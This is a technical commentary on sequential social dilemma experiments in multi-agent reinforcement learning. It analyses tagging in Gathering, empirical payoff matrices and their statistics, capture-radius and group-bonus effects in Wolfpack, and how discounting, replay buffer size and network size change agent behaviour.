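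The model treats c as a constant, but picking speed depends on how far apart the ripe apples are and how well the player plans its route. In Gallego's ten-player Gathering, a simple program that always walks to the nearest apple collected 1.29 apples per step for the whole group, while the best programs written by a language model collected 4.59, or 96% of the maximum supply. Apples on the same map can therefore become scarce as players get more skilled. A pair of learners may start training when tagging isn't worthwhile and cross the threshold just by getting better at picking apples.

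Gallego describes one policy that divides the map into territories and never fires the beam. This is consistent with the model, because all ten players ran the same code and the language model had instructions to raise the average reward per player. Moving apples between players would not have raised that average. Even a selfish player would have had less reason to tag in that game. When n players share a fully harvested supply, removing one benefits everyone left on the map, and the attacker makes a net gain only if L > k(n − 1). With ten players and a 25-step time-out, the attacker would have to complete the tag in under three steps.

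k is not fixed either. It rises if a rival learns to dodge or if the rules require more hits. Doubling k from 8 to 16 would move the start of greed from 13.2 to 16.4 and remove fear entirely at a time-out of 25. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) reports a change in the same direction, in a simulated world where agents forage and can kill each other. Halving the damage of an attack, so that one attack no longer killed, made agents attack considerably less often and spend more time eating. Halving it again made less difference. Death is permanent in that world and populations can grow, so only the direction of the effect carries over to Gathering.

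The duel is also simpler here than in the actual game. If both players can tag each other on the same step, as in the bug that *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* corrected, some duels have no winner and P falls.

The model compares payoffs and contains no learning, so it can't show whether a small network would find a profitable tagging policy. Discounting alone changes little at the default setting. With γ = 0.99, the first tag breaks even at a respawn time of about 13.8 instead of 13.2.

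### What a finer sweep could test

An experimenter could measure the model's inputs instead of assuming them. Running a trained player alone on a map with very fast regrowth would give c, and recordings of players that tag successfully would give k. The map's designer already knows the number of sites. With those three numbers fixed, the formula for the start of greed has no free parameters.

The sharpest test would vary the respawn time one step at a time around the predicted threshold, and repeat this for several time-out lengths. With the illustrative numbers, tagging should begin at a respawn time of 18 for a time-out of 10, 13.2 for a time-out of 25, and 10.8 for a time-out of 100. Doubling the number of apple sites should double all three thresholds. If tagging rose smoothly across the whole range and the curve didn't shift with the time-out, that would be evidence against the threshold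 account. Even if the account is right, the onset should be somewhat gradual, because skill varies between pairs and apples don't arrive evenly.

Time-outs shorter than k can serve as a control, because tagging then never yields a net gain, however scarce the apples. If players still fired more as apples became scarcer, the increase would have to come from something else, such as idle shots by players with nothing to pick.

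An experimenter could test the Stag Hunt region by training two groups of pairs with plentiful apples and long time-outs, one starting from policies that already tag and the other from policies that don't. If the model is right, each group should tend to keep its initial behavior. If the tagging pairs reliably became peaceful, fear would matter less in the actual game than L > 2k implies. There is already some reason to suspect this, since most of the dilemmas Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

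## Turning trained policies into a payoff matrix

The payoffs in the worked calculation came from a formula, whereas Leibo and colleagues measured theirs in matches between trained policies. These measurements form an empirical payoff matrix, a two-by-two table that treats the choice between a peaceful policy and an aggressive one as a single decision. Its entries depend on which policies the experimenters pick and how many episodes they run.

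### The procedure

For Gathering, the estimate takes seven steps.

1. Form two pools of trained policies, one of cooperators and one of defectors.
2. Choose the respawn time and time-out at which the policies will play.
3. Draw one cooperator and one defector for each player.
4. Play an episode of each pairing in the table below and record what both players collect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh draws until the averages settle. These averages are R, P, S and T.
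6. Test the four inequalities, then plot greed (T − R) against fear (P − S).
7. Return to step 2 with the next combination of respawn time and time-out.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's reward counts towards | Player 2's reward counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | R | R |
| Cooperator | Defector | S | T |
| Defector | Cooperator | T | S |
| Defector | Defector | P | P |

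An episode between a cooperator and a defector gives one sample of S and one of T. Playing the match again with the starting positions swapped keeps the benefit of a better position from being mistaken for a benefit of defecting.

The formal definition uses discounted payoffs, but Leibo and colleagues do not say whether they discounted the rewards before averaging them. With a discount of 0.99, about 95% of the weight falls on the first 300 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Discounting slightly lowers greed, because an attacker spends time aiming before it gets the map to itself. Anyone who repeats the analysis should state whether they discounted the rewards.

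### The matrices found in Gathering

Each matrix becomes one point on a graph, with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical. Prisoner's Dilemmas lie in the upper right, Chicken in the upper left, Stag Hunt in the lower right, and games with neither greed nor fear in the lower left.

Most of the Gathering matrices that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues also plot matrices that were not dilemmas, either because R did not exceed P or because greed and fear were both absent. They give no counts, so the text leaves open whether nine settings in ten were dilemmas or only two in ten. In their introduction, they state more flatly that both games have Prisoner's Dilemma matrices, although Wolfpack's also included Chicken and Stag Hunt. The wording in the results section is better to quote because it is more careful.

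The paper attributes greed in Gathering to the chance to take all the apples. It attributes fear to the gap between P, the payoff when both players tag each other, and S, the payoff to a player who gets tagged but never tags back. P exceeds S because players who tag each other each get some time alone with the apples, while a player who never tags back gets none.

This explanation depends on how well the cooperators defend themselves. A cooperator that was good at dodging would raise S and so reduce fear. The cooperators in these matches had trained beside fairly peaceful partners, so they had little practice at dodging. Some of the measured fear may come from this inexperience with attackers.

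The graph also leaves out part of the test. The third condition, 2R > T + S, involves the size of R, which a reader can't recover from greed and fear alone. Rearranging the terms gives

2R − T − S = (R − P) + fear − greed.

So if R > P and greed is no larger than fear, the third condition holds. Points above the diagonal where greed equals fear meet it only if R − P is larger than greed minus fear. Leibo and colleagues refer to all four conditions in the text, but the caption to their graph says only that a matrix is not a dilemma if R > P fails or if there is neither greed nor fear. A point well above the diagonal in the Prisoner's Dilemma corner could therefore fail the third condition without the graph showing it.

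### What players learn and what policies earn

The most important choice in the procedure is where to get the two pools of policies. Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from settings with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and their defectors from settings with scarce apples and long time-outs. They used these pools to estimate a payoff matrix for every setting on the grid.

Respawn time affects both what players learn in training and what a given policy earns when it plays. The beam-use sweep was about learning, because the experimenters trained each pair at the setting where they measured it. The matrices are about earnings, because the rules change while the pools of policies stay the same. Any rise in greed from one setting to the next must therefore come from the rules or from chance.

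The drawback is that the matrix at a setting need not describe the players trained there. Suppose the matrix at a middling respawn time is R = 50, S = 20, T = 60 and P = 35 apples per episode, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players trained at that setting might leave each other alone and collect 50 each, because neither learned to tag effectively. Or they might tag each other clumsily and collect 25 each, which is less than P. The matrix would be the same in both cases. It measures what a player would gain by swapping a policy from one pool for a policy from the other, but it does not measure whether learning at that setting leads to either.

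The same goes for the richest maps. The defectors placed on them learned to shoot on maps where apples were scarce, and because their networks no longer change, they may keep shooting even when it gains them nothing. If they do, P reflects a conflict that players trained on a rich map might never have had.

An experimenter could connect the two kinds of result by taking a policy trained at each setting and playing it against both pools at that setting. If it earned about T against cooperators and about P against defectors, the matrix would be a fair guide to its situation. If it earned more than the pool policies in both matches, the matrix would leave out the best available way to play.

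Payoffs depend on the environment settings, so a result from one version of a game doesn't carry over to another. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) used different settings for its experiment with people and its model, so the researchers checked separately that each version was a social dilemma.

Training the pools in different places also means that they may differ in skill as well as aggression. Players from scarce maps may have become better at finding apples, or may have spent so much time shooting that they became worse. Either difference would affect T − R, the measure of greed. For example, if cooperators average 100 apples beside each other and a defector averages 115 beside a cooperator, T − R is 15. If the same defector still collects 110 with its beam disabled, only 5 of those 15 apples come from tagging.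 Running all four pairings again with the beam disabled would measure this at every setting, but would double the number of episodes.

### Deciding who counts as a defector

The formal definition labels policies by their behavior, using two thresholds of aggressiveness. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) uses the same definition. In the Gathering analysis, however, Leibo and colleagues chose the policies for each pool by the environment they were trained in, and described the pools as low-aggression and high-aggression policies.

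The two methods agree if every policy in the cooperator pool fires its beam less often than every policy in the defector pool. The highest beam-use rate in the cooperator pool and the lowest in the defector pool would show whether this is true, but the 2017 text includes neither number.

Labeling policies by training environment prevents anyone from adjusting the cut-off after seeing the payoffs, but learners from the same environment can turn out differently. If one pair trained with scarce apples stayed peaceful, the experimenter would still count both players as defectors, and their rewards would pull T and P towards what cooperators earn. Greed and fear would then look smaller than they are between truly aggressive and truly peaceful policies.

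A threshold on behavior avoids that mistake, but it requires choosing where to measure the behavior. The beam-use rate depends on the policy, its partner and the map. A policy that rarely fires when apples are plentiful may fire often on a bare map, where it receives observations that were rare in its training. The safest practice is to record beam use during the matrix episodes themselves. If the supposed cooperators exceed their threshold at some setting, their average reward there is not R, even if they stayed below the threshold in training.

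With two thresholds, policies that fall between them belong to neither pool. Leaving them out makes the contrast clearer, but the matrix then compares only extremes. A policy that shoots only when a rival comes close might do better than policies from either pool. Players would then have no reason to settle on "mutual defection", even though the matrix looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* drops the thresholds and lets any two policies form a matrix, as long as one is more cooperative than the other. With five policies ranked by beam use, this gives ten matrices per setting. Greed might be large between the two extremes but absent between neighbours, in which case a slightly aggressive player would gain nothing by becoming slightly more aggressive.

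Other researchers have labeled players as cooperators or defectors without relying on the training environment. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) uses two different learning algorithms to produce the cooperators and defectors in a "Civilization Game", after checking that one algorithm produces cooperation and the other defection. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), the players are all copies of one language model, GPT-6-Luna, and their prompts differ only in a passage about the player's role. In the cleaning game, cooperators are told to care about the whole group, and defectors to care only about their own score. Using one model for both roles largely removes the difference in skill that separate training can introduce. But the instructions don't guarantee how players will behave. The defector's prompt doesn't forbid cleaning, so a defector could still help the group if it judged that cleaning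 would get it more apples.

Each of these matrices covers only a small sample of a huge set of possible policies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the general method, which builds a model of a game from simulations instead of writing its payoffs down. They call a game limited to a chosen set of strategies a restricted game. An outcome that is stable in a restricted game may not be stable once players have more options. For example, if both players in rock-paper-scissors may choose only rock or paper, both should always play paper. Once scissors is allowed, either player can do better by switching to it.

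The equivalent test in Gathering is to freeze the defectors, train a new player against them at the same setting, and see what it earns. If it collects more than P, mutual defection between the pool policies is not an equilibrium of the full game. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* builds on a method that does this repeatedly, each time finding a solution of the current matrix, training a new policy against it and adding that policy to the matrix. To compare runs fairly, the researchers also test each solution against policies from other runs, since a solution can look stable merely because its own pool contains no good reply.

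### How many episodes are enough

Each entry in the matrix is an average over episodes that vary by chance. Suppose the rewards in every cell have a standard deviation of 20 apples, and each average uses 100 episodes with one reward counted from each. The standard error of one average is 20 / √100 = 2 apples. For the difference between two such averages it is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 apples.

A measured greed of 3 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −2.5 to 8.5. That range includes games with substantial greed and games where defecting against a cooperator loses apples. With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true greed of 3 would require about 700 episodes per cell.

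Noise also produces false dilemmas, because the fourth condition requires only greed or fear to be positive. If the true values of both are zero, R is well above P, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, at least one estimate will be positive 75% of the time, and the experimenter will wrongly report a dilemma. Even if greed and fear are both one standard error below zero, this will happen about 29% of the time. Points near the centre of the greed-and-fear graph therefore deserve little trust without error bars.

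Leibo and colleagues continued until the cell values converged, but do not say how they judged this. Stopping once the average looks steady can mean stopping too soon. After 100 episodes in the example, one more episode typically moves the average by about 0.2 apples, while the average may easily be off by 2.

More episodes also can't make up for having too few policies. If each pool contains five policies whose true average harvests have a standard deviation of 10 apples, the standard error of a cell stays at about 10 / √5 = 4.5 apples however many episodes they play. Pairing policies that trained together can also raise R, because two peaceful players may have learned to use different parts of the map, which wouldn't help either of them with a new partner. Drawing the two players from separate training runs avoids this.

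*Escaping the State of Nature* shows some of the variation between payoff matrices by repeating its whole measurement 15 times. Each repeat consists of one match between two cooperators, one between two defectors, and one between a cooperator and a defector. Each match lasts 100,000 steps.

Wellman and colleagues describe several ways of planning and checking such estimates. One is to calculate in advance how many episodes would guarantee a given accuracy. Suppose a player can collect between 0 and 200 apples per episode, and we want a 95% chance that all four averages are within 1.5 apples of their true values, so that greed is off by at most 3. A formula that uses only the range of possible rewards (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

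200² × ln(2 × 4 / 0.05) / (2 × 1.5²) ≈ 45,000 episodes per cell.

Bennett's inequality, which also uses the standard deviation of 20, brings this down to about 2,300. Both figures are conservative because they must hold for any distribution with that range, or with that range and spread. Even so, running 2,300 episodes without learning in each of four pairings, at 1,000 steps per episode, takes 9.2 million steps, less than a quarter of the 40 million needed to train one pair.

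The experimenter can also adjust for luck. If some starting positions are closer to the apples, a cell's average payoff may be high only because its players happened to start in good positions. The experimenter can estimate how much a good start raises the payoff and correct each average accordingly, a technique called control variates. In a simulated supply-chain game, where one run took seven hours of processor time and demand varied a lot, correcting for the level of demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half. The reduction in Gathering would depend on how much starting positions affect payoffs.

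The bootstrap is probably the most useful check on a sweep that has already been run. The experimenter draws episodes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before. This gives a slightly different matrix, and repeating it a thousand times shows how often each type of game comes up. A result such as "Prisoner's Dilemma in 70% of the resampled matrices and Stag Hunt in 25%" is far more informative than a single colored dot. In Gathering, the two players' rewards from a mixed episode should stay together, since one player's gain is often the other's loss. The experimenter should also resample the policies, or the result will ignore differences between training runs.

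An experimenter can also run more episodes for some settings than for others. A setting where greed is 30 apples needs few episodes to classify, while one where it is close to zero may need thousands. The survey covers algorithms that sample in growing batches and stop sampling whatever they have already estimated accurately enough. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how accurate is enough, because someone who checks after every batch and stops as soon as greed looks positive will conclude too often that it is.

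### A Prisoner's Dilemma that fails the third test

The two-player Harvest matrix that Altmann and colleagues published in January 2026 shows how looking only at greed and fear can mislead researchers. Its greed of 0.6 and fear of 0.07 per step put it in the Prisoner's Dilemma corner of the graph, though far above the diagonal. It has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma but fails the third condition, because greed exceeds fear by 0.53, while R − P is only 0.24.

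Rounding can't explain the failure, since R is about 0.3 and would have to be above 0.445 for the matrix to pass. Sampling error is harder to rule out, because Altmann and colleagues don't report how many episodes they averaged or how much the results varied. They present the matrix as confirming a 2017 finding by Leibo and colleagues that Harvest can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the apple game in that study was Gathering, where apples return after a fixed time.

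The problem most likely comes from the choice of policies. Altmann and colleagues describe cooperators as players that don't tag and sometimes wait for apples to regrow, and defectors as players that tag and harvest so completely that nothing regrows. An apple is worth 1 and every step costs 0.01, so a T of 0.9 per step means picking an apple on about 91% of steps. A defector facing a cooperator therefore had apples within reach for nearly the whole episode, so it can't have been stripping the map in that match. Two cooperators together picked an apple on only about 62% of steps, which suggests that they were waiting more than they needed to. Less patient cooperators might have raised R enough to satisfy the third condition, or they might have run out of apples. Testing cooperators with different levels of patience would show which would happen.

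Willis and colleagues found a similar case in a mushroom-picking game whose design seemed to reward players for putting themselves ahead of the group. They measured the payoffs and concluded that the game was not a social dilemma, because the group's total was highest with one defector present.

Altmann and colleagues apply the third condition only to the repeated game, a common but not universal convention. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) includes the condition in its definition of any two-player social dilemma, as the requirement that the group prefers mutual cooperation to one-sided defection.

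The stricter definition makes more sense for games like Harvest and Gathering. An episode lasts hundreds of steps, so two players have time to swap roles within it even if they choose their policies only once. The players in the 2017 sweeps had no memory and could hardly have kept track of turns, but an experimenter could write a simple program that swaps the tagger and victim halfway through. By Altmann and colleagues' figures, each player would then average about 0.445 per step, compared with 0.3 for each player in the pair labeled as cooperating.

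## Varying capture radius and group bonus in Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of wolves with different capture radii and group bonuses (r_team / r_lone). Because a wolf defects by taking the prey alone, they counted how many wolves were near the prey when one of them touched it. Raising either the radius or the bonus led to more wolves per capture.

The group bonus result is good evidence that the wolves hunted differently, but the capture radius result is weaker evidence because the radius also determines which wolves count as present at a capture.

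### Wolves per capture

Leibo and colleagues plot two minus the average number of wolves per capture. Each capture has either one or two wolves inside the radius, so this difference equals the share of captures made by a lone wolf. High values indicate defection, as high beam-use rates do in Gathering. For both games, the paper reports the tested settings and measured rates only in plots.

The average number of wolves per capture doesn't show how many captures the wolves made. Suppose r_lone is 1 and the group bonus is 2. A pair that makes 30 captures in an episode, 6 of them jointly, averages 1.2 and collects 48 points. A pair that makes 10 captures, all of them joint, has the maximum average of 2 but collects only 40 points. Anyone repeating the sweep should also report captures per episode.

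The measure also describes a pair, unlike the beam-use rate, which is for one player. If one wolf always waits for its partner and the other never does, some captures will still be joint, and the average won't show which wolf waited. To label wolves individually, an experimenter could record how often each one reaches the prey first and waits before touching it.

### Meeting first, or finding the prey and waiting

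Training produced two cooperative policies. In one, the wolves found each other and moved together to hunt the prey. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited for its partner to arrive before capturing it. Leibo and colleagues don't say which was more common, or at which settings.

Later work describes two cooperative strategies in Wolfpack. In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) trained wolves in a simplified version of the game. The cooperative wolves typically moved towards each other, then approached the prey together, often by different routes around obstacles. *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Ji, Qin and Lei, 2023), a student project at ETH Zurich, describes the cooperative policy as waiting inside the capture radius.

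Waiting near the prey and looking for the partner first lead to different results when the partner hunts alone. If the waiting wolf reached the prey first, it is already inside the capture radius when the lone hunter catches the prey, so both receive r_team. A wolf that is still looking for its partner probably gets nothing.

### What greed and fear mean for a wolf

Greed is what a wolf next to the prey would gain by not waiting for a partner that would have waited for it. Fear is what the wolf would lose by waiting for a partner that hunts alone. Leibo and colleagues found Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma matrices in Wolfpack, using the same estimation procedure as in Gathering, but they don't explain what produced each type.

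An invented model shows one way all three could arise. In it, r_lone is 1, r_team is 2, and each wolf is equally likely to reach the prey first. A lone hunter captures the prey at once. A waiting wolf holds off until its partner arrives, and the prey may escape before then. The capture radius is small enough to ignore cases where the partner is already inside it. The payoffs are average rewards per hunt.

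| Cooperating policy | Chance of a joint capture | R | S | T | P | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the prey | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Wait at the prey | 0.5 with a cooperator, 0.6 if a lone hunter is on its way | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | Chicken |
| Wait at the prey | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | no dilemma |
| Meet first | 0.6 with a cooperator, none with a lone hunter | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Stag Hunt |

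The Prisoner's Dilemma arises when the prey usually escapes a waiting wolf. A joint capture gives twice the reward of a lone capture but happens only 40% of the time, so taking the prey immediately is better whatever the partner does. In the Chicken row, a lone hunter heads straight for the prey and arrives sooner than a cautious partner would. Each wolf then does best by waiting when its partner hunts and hunting when its partner waits.

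In the last two rows, the rewards are the same and two cooperators are equally likely to succeed. Waiting creates no dilemma, but meeting first creates a Stag Hunt, because a wolf that goes looking for a lone hunter gets nothing. A pool of cooperators that mixes the two policies would give an average of the two matrices, which might not describe either policy.

Changing the bonus can also change the type of game. If the chance of a joint capture is w with either kind of partner, and the bonus is b, then greed and fear are both (1 − wb)/2. When w is 0.4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for bonuses between 1.25 and 2.5. Below that range, two wolves that wait do no better than two that hunt alone. Above it, a wolf does better by waiting, whichever kind of partner it has.

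R also depends on whether two cooperators can work together. When O'Callaghan and Mannion played a cooperative wolf against a copy of itself, the two often landed on the same square and then made identical moves until the episode ended. Each could see only one wolf, so it saw no partner to hunt with. Pairing wolves trained from different random seeds solved the problem, which is a reason not to pair a policy with its own copy when building a matrix.

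### One dilemma or three

In their introduction, Leibo and colleagues name the Prisoner's Dilemma as their main result for both games, although Wolfpack also produced the other two types. These findings are consistent if the introduction means that each game yields a Prisoner's Dilemma at some settings. Leibo and colleagues put it this way in their discussion, where they write that both games *contain* dilemmas of that type.

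That weaker claim is enough to support the paper's argument that games with the same kind of matrix can differ in which policy is harder to learn. But at settings where Wolfpack is a Stag Hunt, its matrix already distinguishes it from a Gathering Prisoner's Dilemma. Calling Wolfpack a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a poor summary of the sweep, and the text doesn't include the counts needed to tell whether that is the most common type.

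### A larger radius counts more wolves

The capture radius is measured in steps along the grid, which is why the region is a diamond. A diamond of radius k covers 2k(k + 1) + 1 cells, so a radius of 2 covers 13 cells and a radius of 6 covers 85. On an invented board of 400 open cells, a partner placed at random would be inside the smaller diamond about 3% of the time and the larger one about 21% of the time. Wolves per capture would rise from 1.03 to 1.21 without any change in behavior. (O’Callaghan and Mannion put the original grid at 20 × 20, which is 400 cells before subtracting any walls.)

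The effect is probably larger in practice, since both wolves are chasing the same prey. Suppose two wolves hunt independently, starting at distances drawn evenly from 1 to 20 steps from a stationary prey and walking straight to it. When the first one arrives, the second is within 2 steps 23.5% of the time and within 6 steps 54.5% of the time. At the larger radius, more than half their captures therefore count as joint even though neither wolf waited for the other.

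The remedy is to score every policy at one common radius. The experimenter still trains and rewards each pair at its own radius, but records the partner's distance from the prey at every capture and later counts the captures where the partner was within, say, 3 steps. The lone hunters in the example would then get the same score whatever radius they trained with.

No single scoring radius is fair to every pair of wolves, however. Wolves trained with a radius of 6 might learn to capture the prey as soon as their partner is 5 steps away, which is cooperation under their training rules but would be scored as lone hunting with a radius of 3. Reporting the whole distribution of partner distances at capture avoids having to choose a radius.

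Leibo and colleagues do not mention using the same radius to score every pair. They describe the plotted quantity only as an average number of wolves per capture, so they probably counted the wolves within whatever radius each pair trained with. Some of the rise with radius may therefore come from counting wolves over a larger area, but we cannot tell how much from the text.

The group bonus doesn't have this problem, since changing it doesn't change which wolves count as inside the diamond. In DeepMind's blog post, Leibo and colleagues show the lone-wolf capture rate falling as the bonus rises, for both network sizes they compare. A bonus of 1 can also provide a baseline for each radius. At that bonus, a wolf that reaches the prey first gains nothing by waiting, so joint captures come from accidents and from partners staying close to share the reward. If a higher bonus raises joint captures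 above that baseline at the same radius, the wolves must be hunting differently.

### Why radius and bonus are not interchangeable

A larger radius also pays lone hunters by accident. Whenever the second hunter happens to be close enough, both receive r_team without having cooperated. To include this in the model, let a be the chance that the partner is already inside the radius when the first wolf arrives, and s the chance that the prey stays put until a partner outside it gets there. Then

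greed = fear = (1 − a)(1 − sb)/2,

R − P = (1 − a)(sb − 1/2).

The table takes a from the example of two lone hunters and sets s to 0.4.

| Radius | Group bonus | R | P | R − P | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.62 | 1.09 | 0.54 | −0.08 |

Raising the capture radius from 2 to 6 increases the reward of two lone hunters by more than half. This makes defecting less tempting but also reduces the pair's gain from cooperating, since waiting for a partner only matters when the partner isn't already close. If the radius covered the whole map, every capture would give both wolves r_team, and they would gain nothing by cooperating. Raising the group bonus from 2 to 3 removes greed and more than doubles the gain from cooperating.

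A larger radius can still encourage waiting in a way the model leaves out, because a partner has less far to come, so the prey has less time to escape and s should rise. Accidental joint captures might also help early in training by giving wolves experience of r_team before they know how to hunt together. Recording partner distances throughout training would help separate these effects from the increase in joint captures that comes simply from counting partners who are farther away.

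### Later versions of Wolfpack

O'Callaghan and Mannion ran the closest experiment to a repeat of the bonus sweep. They kept the radius at 3 and varied the weights each wolf put on lone and team captures. A single network took these weights as input, so they could change a wolf's preferences without retraining it. The five pairs of weights used in training correspond to group bonuses of 0, 1/3, 1, 3 and infinity. They ran 250 episodes at each setting and found that team captures were more common when both wolves put more weight on them.

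This agrees with the 2017 result, but the test was easier. At the cooperative extreme, a lone capture is worth nothing, so a wolf has no incentive to hunt alone. The prey also moved at random instead of learning to flee, and the wolves could see the whole 16 × 16 grid.

The payoff matrix from that experiment had neither greed nor fear. However, O’Callaghan and Mannion scored cooperative wolves by their team-capture rate and competitive wolves by their lone-capture rate. T − R is therefore a lone-capture rate minus a team-capture rate, which doesn't measure what a wolf with fixed rewards would gain by switching policy. The scoring is reasonable for the matrix's main purpose, which was to compare adjustable wolves with ones trained for a single set of preferences.

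Ji and colleagues rebuilt Wolfpack with a radius of 6 and a group bonus of 5. They remark that cooperation tends to occur naturally when the radius is large, but the share of joint captures in their plot stays between about 8% and 22%. A wolf lost 0.05 points for each step without a capture. Ignoring discounting, a wolf at the prey would do better to wait up to 80 steps for a guaranteed joint capture than to take the prey alone, and trained wolves finished a whole hunt in about 50 steps on average. However, the prey might have escaped during the wait, and the wolves may not have learned to coordinate. Ji and colleagues tested only one radius, so their results don't show whether a smaller one would have lowered the rate further. Their published code would make it easier to test a range of radii.

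In other versions, predators can't capture prey alone, so there are no lone captures to compare with group captures. *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) puts three predators and two prey on a 10 × 10 grid and requires at least two predators next to the prey for a capture. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* has the same requirement and also deducts 0.5 points from a predator that stands next to the prey without a teammate. Because predators are penalized for waiting beside the prey alone, they have a reason to meet first or keep their distance.

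A brief search found no later study that varies the capture radius in Wolfpack, though one may exist. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* suggests that the prey's movement is also worth varying. In its grid-world Stag Hunt, catching the stag together always earned each player 25 points, compared with 2 for foraging. Players learned to hunt together at least some of the time in all four versions where the stag moved towards the nearest player. In three of the four versions where it moved at random, they settled almost entirely on foraging.

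## Varying the learner: network size, discounting and stored experience

Players with larger networks fired the beam more often in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues found this in a third experiment by varying apple respawn time in Gathering and the group bonus in Wolfpack for each kind of learner, then comparing the resulting curves.

| Change to the learner | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
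|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of the future (higher γ) | higher | higher |
| More stored experience | lower | lower |
| Larger network | higher | lower |

The stores held either 100,000 transitions (the default) or 1,000,000. As in the other sweeps, the discounts, network sizes and measured rates appear only in plots, so the text gives only the direction of each effect.

Leibo and colleagues took the idea of varying the learner from social psychology, where researchers have linked cooperation to traits such as trust and concern for future consequences. The discount is the closest thing these learners have to concern for the future. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that the two correspond directly, and they say their model covers only whatever part of cooperation comes from habit.

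### Discounting

A player who tags gives up apples now to get more later, so a learner that discounts steeply has little reason to tag. An apple 25 steps away keeps 78% of its value when γ is 0.99 but only 7% when γ is 0.9. Leibo and colleagues suggest this delay as the likely reason learners with a higher γ tagged more.

The worked calculation for Gathering supports them, provided the discounts are far enough apart. With a 25-step time-out, a first tag starts to pay at a respawn time of about 13.8 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.9, it never pays, however scarce the apples, because the attacker gives up apples immediately and the ones it gains count for less than half. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.926. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995, on the other hand, only moves the starting point from 13.8 to 13.5. (On very poor maps, a learner with a γ of 0.9 might still find some tags worthwhile, because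 the calculation ignores apples that accumulate during aiming.)

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, caring about the future usually makes cooperation easier to sustain, because a player that defects can expect retaliation later. The memoryless players in Gathering mostly can't retaliate, so a far-sighted player loses the main reason not to tag, while the delayed benefit of tagging remains.

Less discounting increased lone hunting in Wolfpack. This result is harder to explain, and Leibo and colleagues don't offer a reason for it. Cooperating takes longer than hunting alone, since a wolf that has found the prey must wait for its partner. If the group bonus is 2 and the prey is sure to stay put, a wolf with a γ of 0.99 should wait up to 68 steps for its partner, and one with a γ of 0.9 only 6. Less discounting should therefore have reduced lone hunting.

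One possible reason is that a higher γ makes learning harder. Each value estimate depends on many more future steps, including the moves of a partner whose behavior keeps changing. This adds noise, which may hurt joint hunting most. If so, the gap in results between discounts should shrink with longer training.

### Stored experience

Leibo and colleagues call the store of past transitions a "batch" and its capacity the "batch size". In most current code, the store is called the replay buffer, and "batch size" means the number of transitions used in one update. Anyone repeating this sweep needs to change the buffer's capacity.

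They argue that a larger store gives each player more experience of the other's policy. In Gathering, this makes it easier to avoid being tagged, and they think the extra experience improves dodging more than aiming. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

"More experience" is a slightly misleading description. If training lasted 40,000 episodes, as in the main Gathering sweep, players took the same number of steps with either store. The smaller store holds the last 100 episodes and the larger one the last 1,000, so a player with the larger store learns from older experience, including moves by earlier versions of its rival. Learning partly from these outdated moves may worsen its aim, and beam use could then fall even if nobody had become better at dodging.

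An experimenter could help decide between these explanations by training a player with the large store against a rival with the small one. If the large store improves dodging, the rival should fire less, because its shots would rarely succeed. If it instead worsens aim, the player with the large store should fire less. The experimenter should also count completed tags, because a player that dodges well may at first draw more shots.

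### Network size and the harder behavior

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how hard each behavior is to learn. In Gathering, tagging is harder to learn because the target moves. In Wolfpack, joint hunting is harder because the wolves must coordinate. Larger networks make these behaviors easier to learn, so agents defect more in Gathering and cooperate more in Wolfpack.

This is a good explanation because it accounts for opposite results in the two games with one cause. But it rests on an argument about the games, and Leibo and colleagues did not measure how hard each behavior was to learn. Without that measurement, we risk circular reasoning by calling a behavior hard because larger networks do it more.

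Aiming may also not be the hard part of tagging. A player's view turns with the player, so a rival in the line of fire always appears in the same column of squares, and even a very small network could learn to fire when something red is there. It may be harder to learn to turn towards a rival off to one side, or to connect two hits with the apples collected many steps later.

An experimenter could test this by temporarily rewarding players for each tag. If small networks then learned to tag as quickly as large ones, aiming would not be what held them back in the original game. Another test is to make aiming easier by widening the beam, as in the commons game, which should narrow the gap in beam use between small and large networks. In Wolfpack, a larger capture radius should narrow the gap in joint captures for the same reason, as long as the experimenter scores every pair at the same radius.

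### Too little capacity or too little training

Leibo and colleagues write that the number of hidden units "may be interpreted as" the agents' cognitive capacity. The summary in DeepMind's blog post uses "cognitive capacity" without that qualification. The phrase suggests something broader than what they changed. The default network has two layers of 32 units and takes in 1,008 numbers, three color values for each of 336 squares. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has about 33,600 adjustable parameters, 96% of them in the first layer. A network with 64 units per layer would have about 69,300, but no additional memory or ability to plan.

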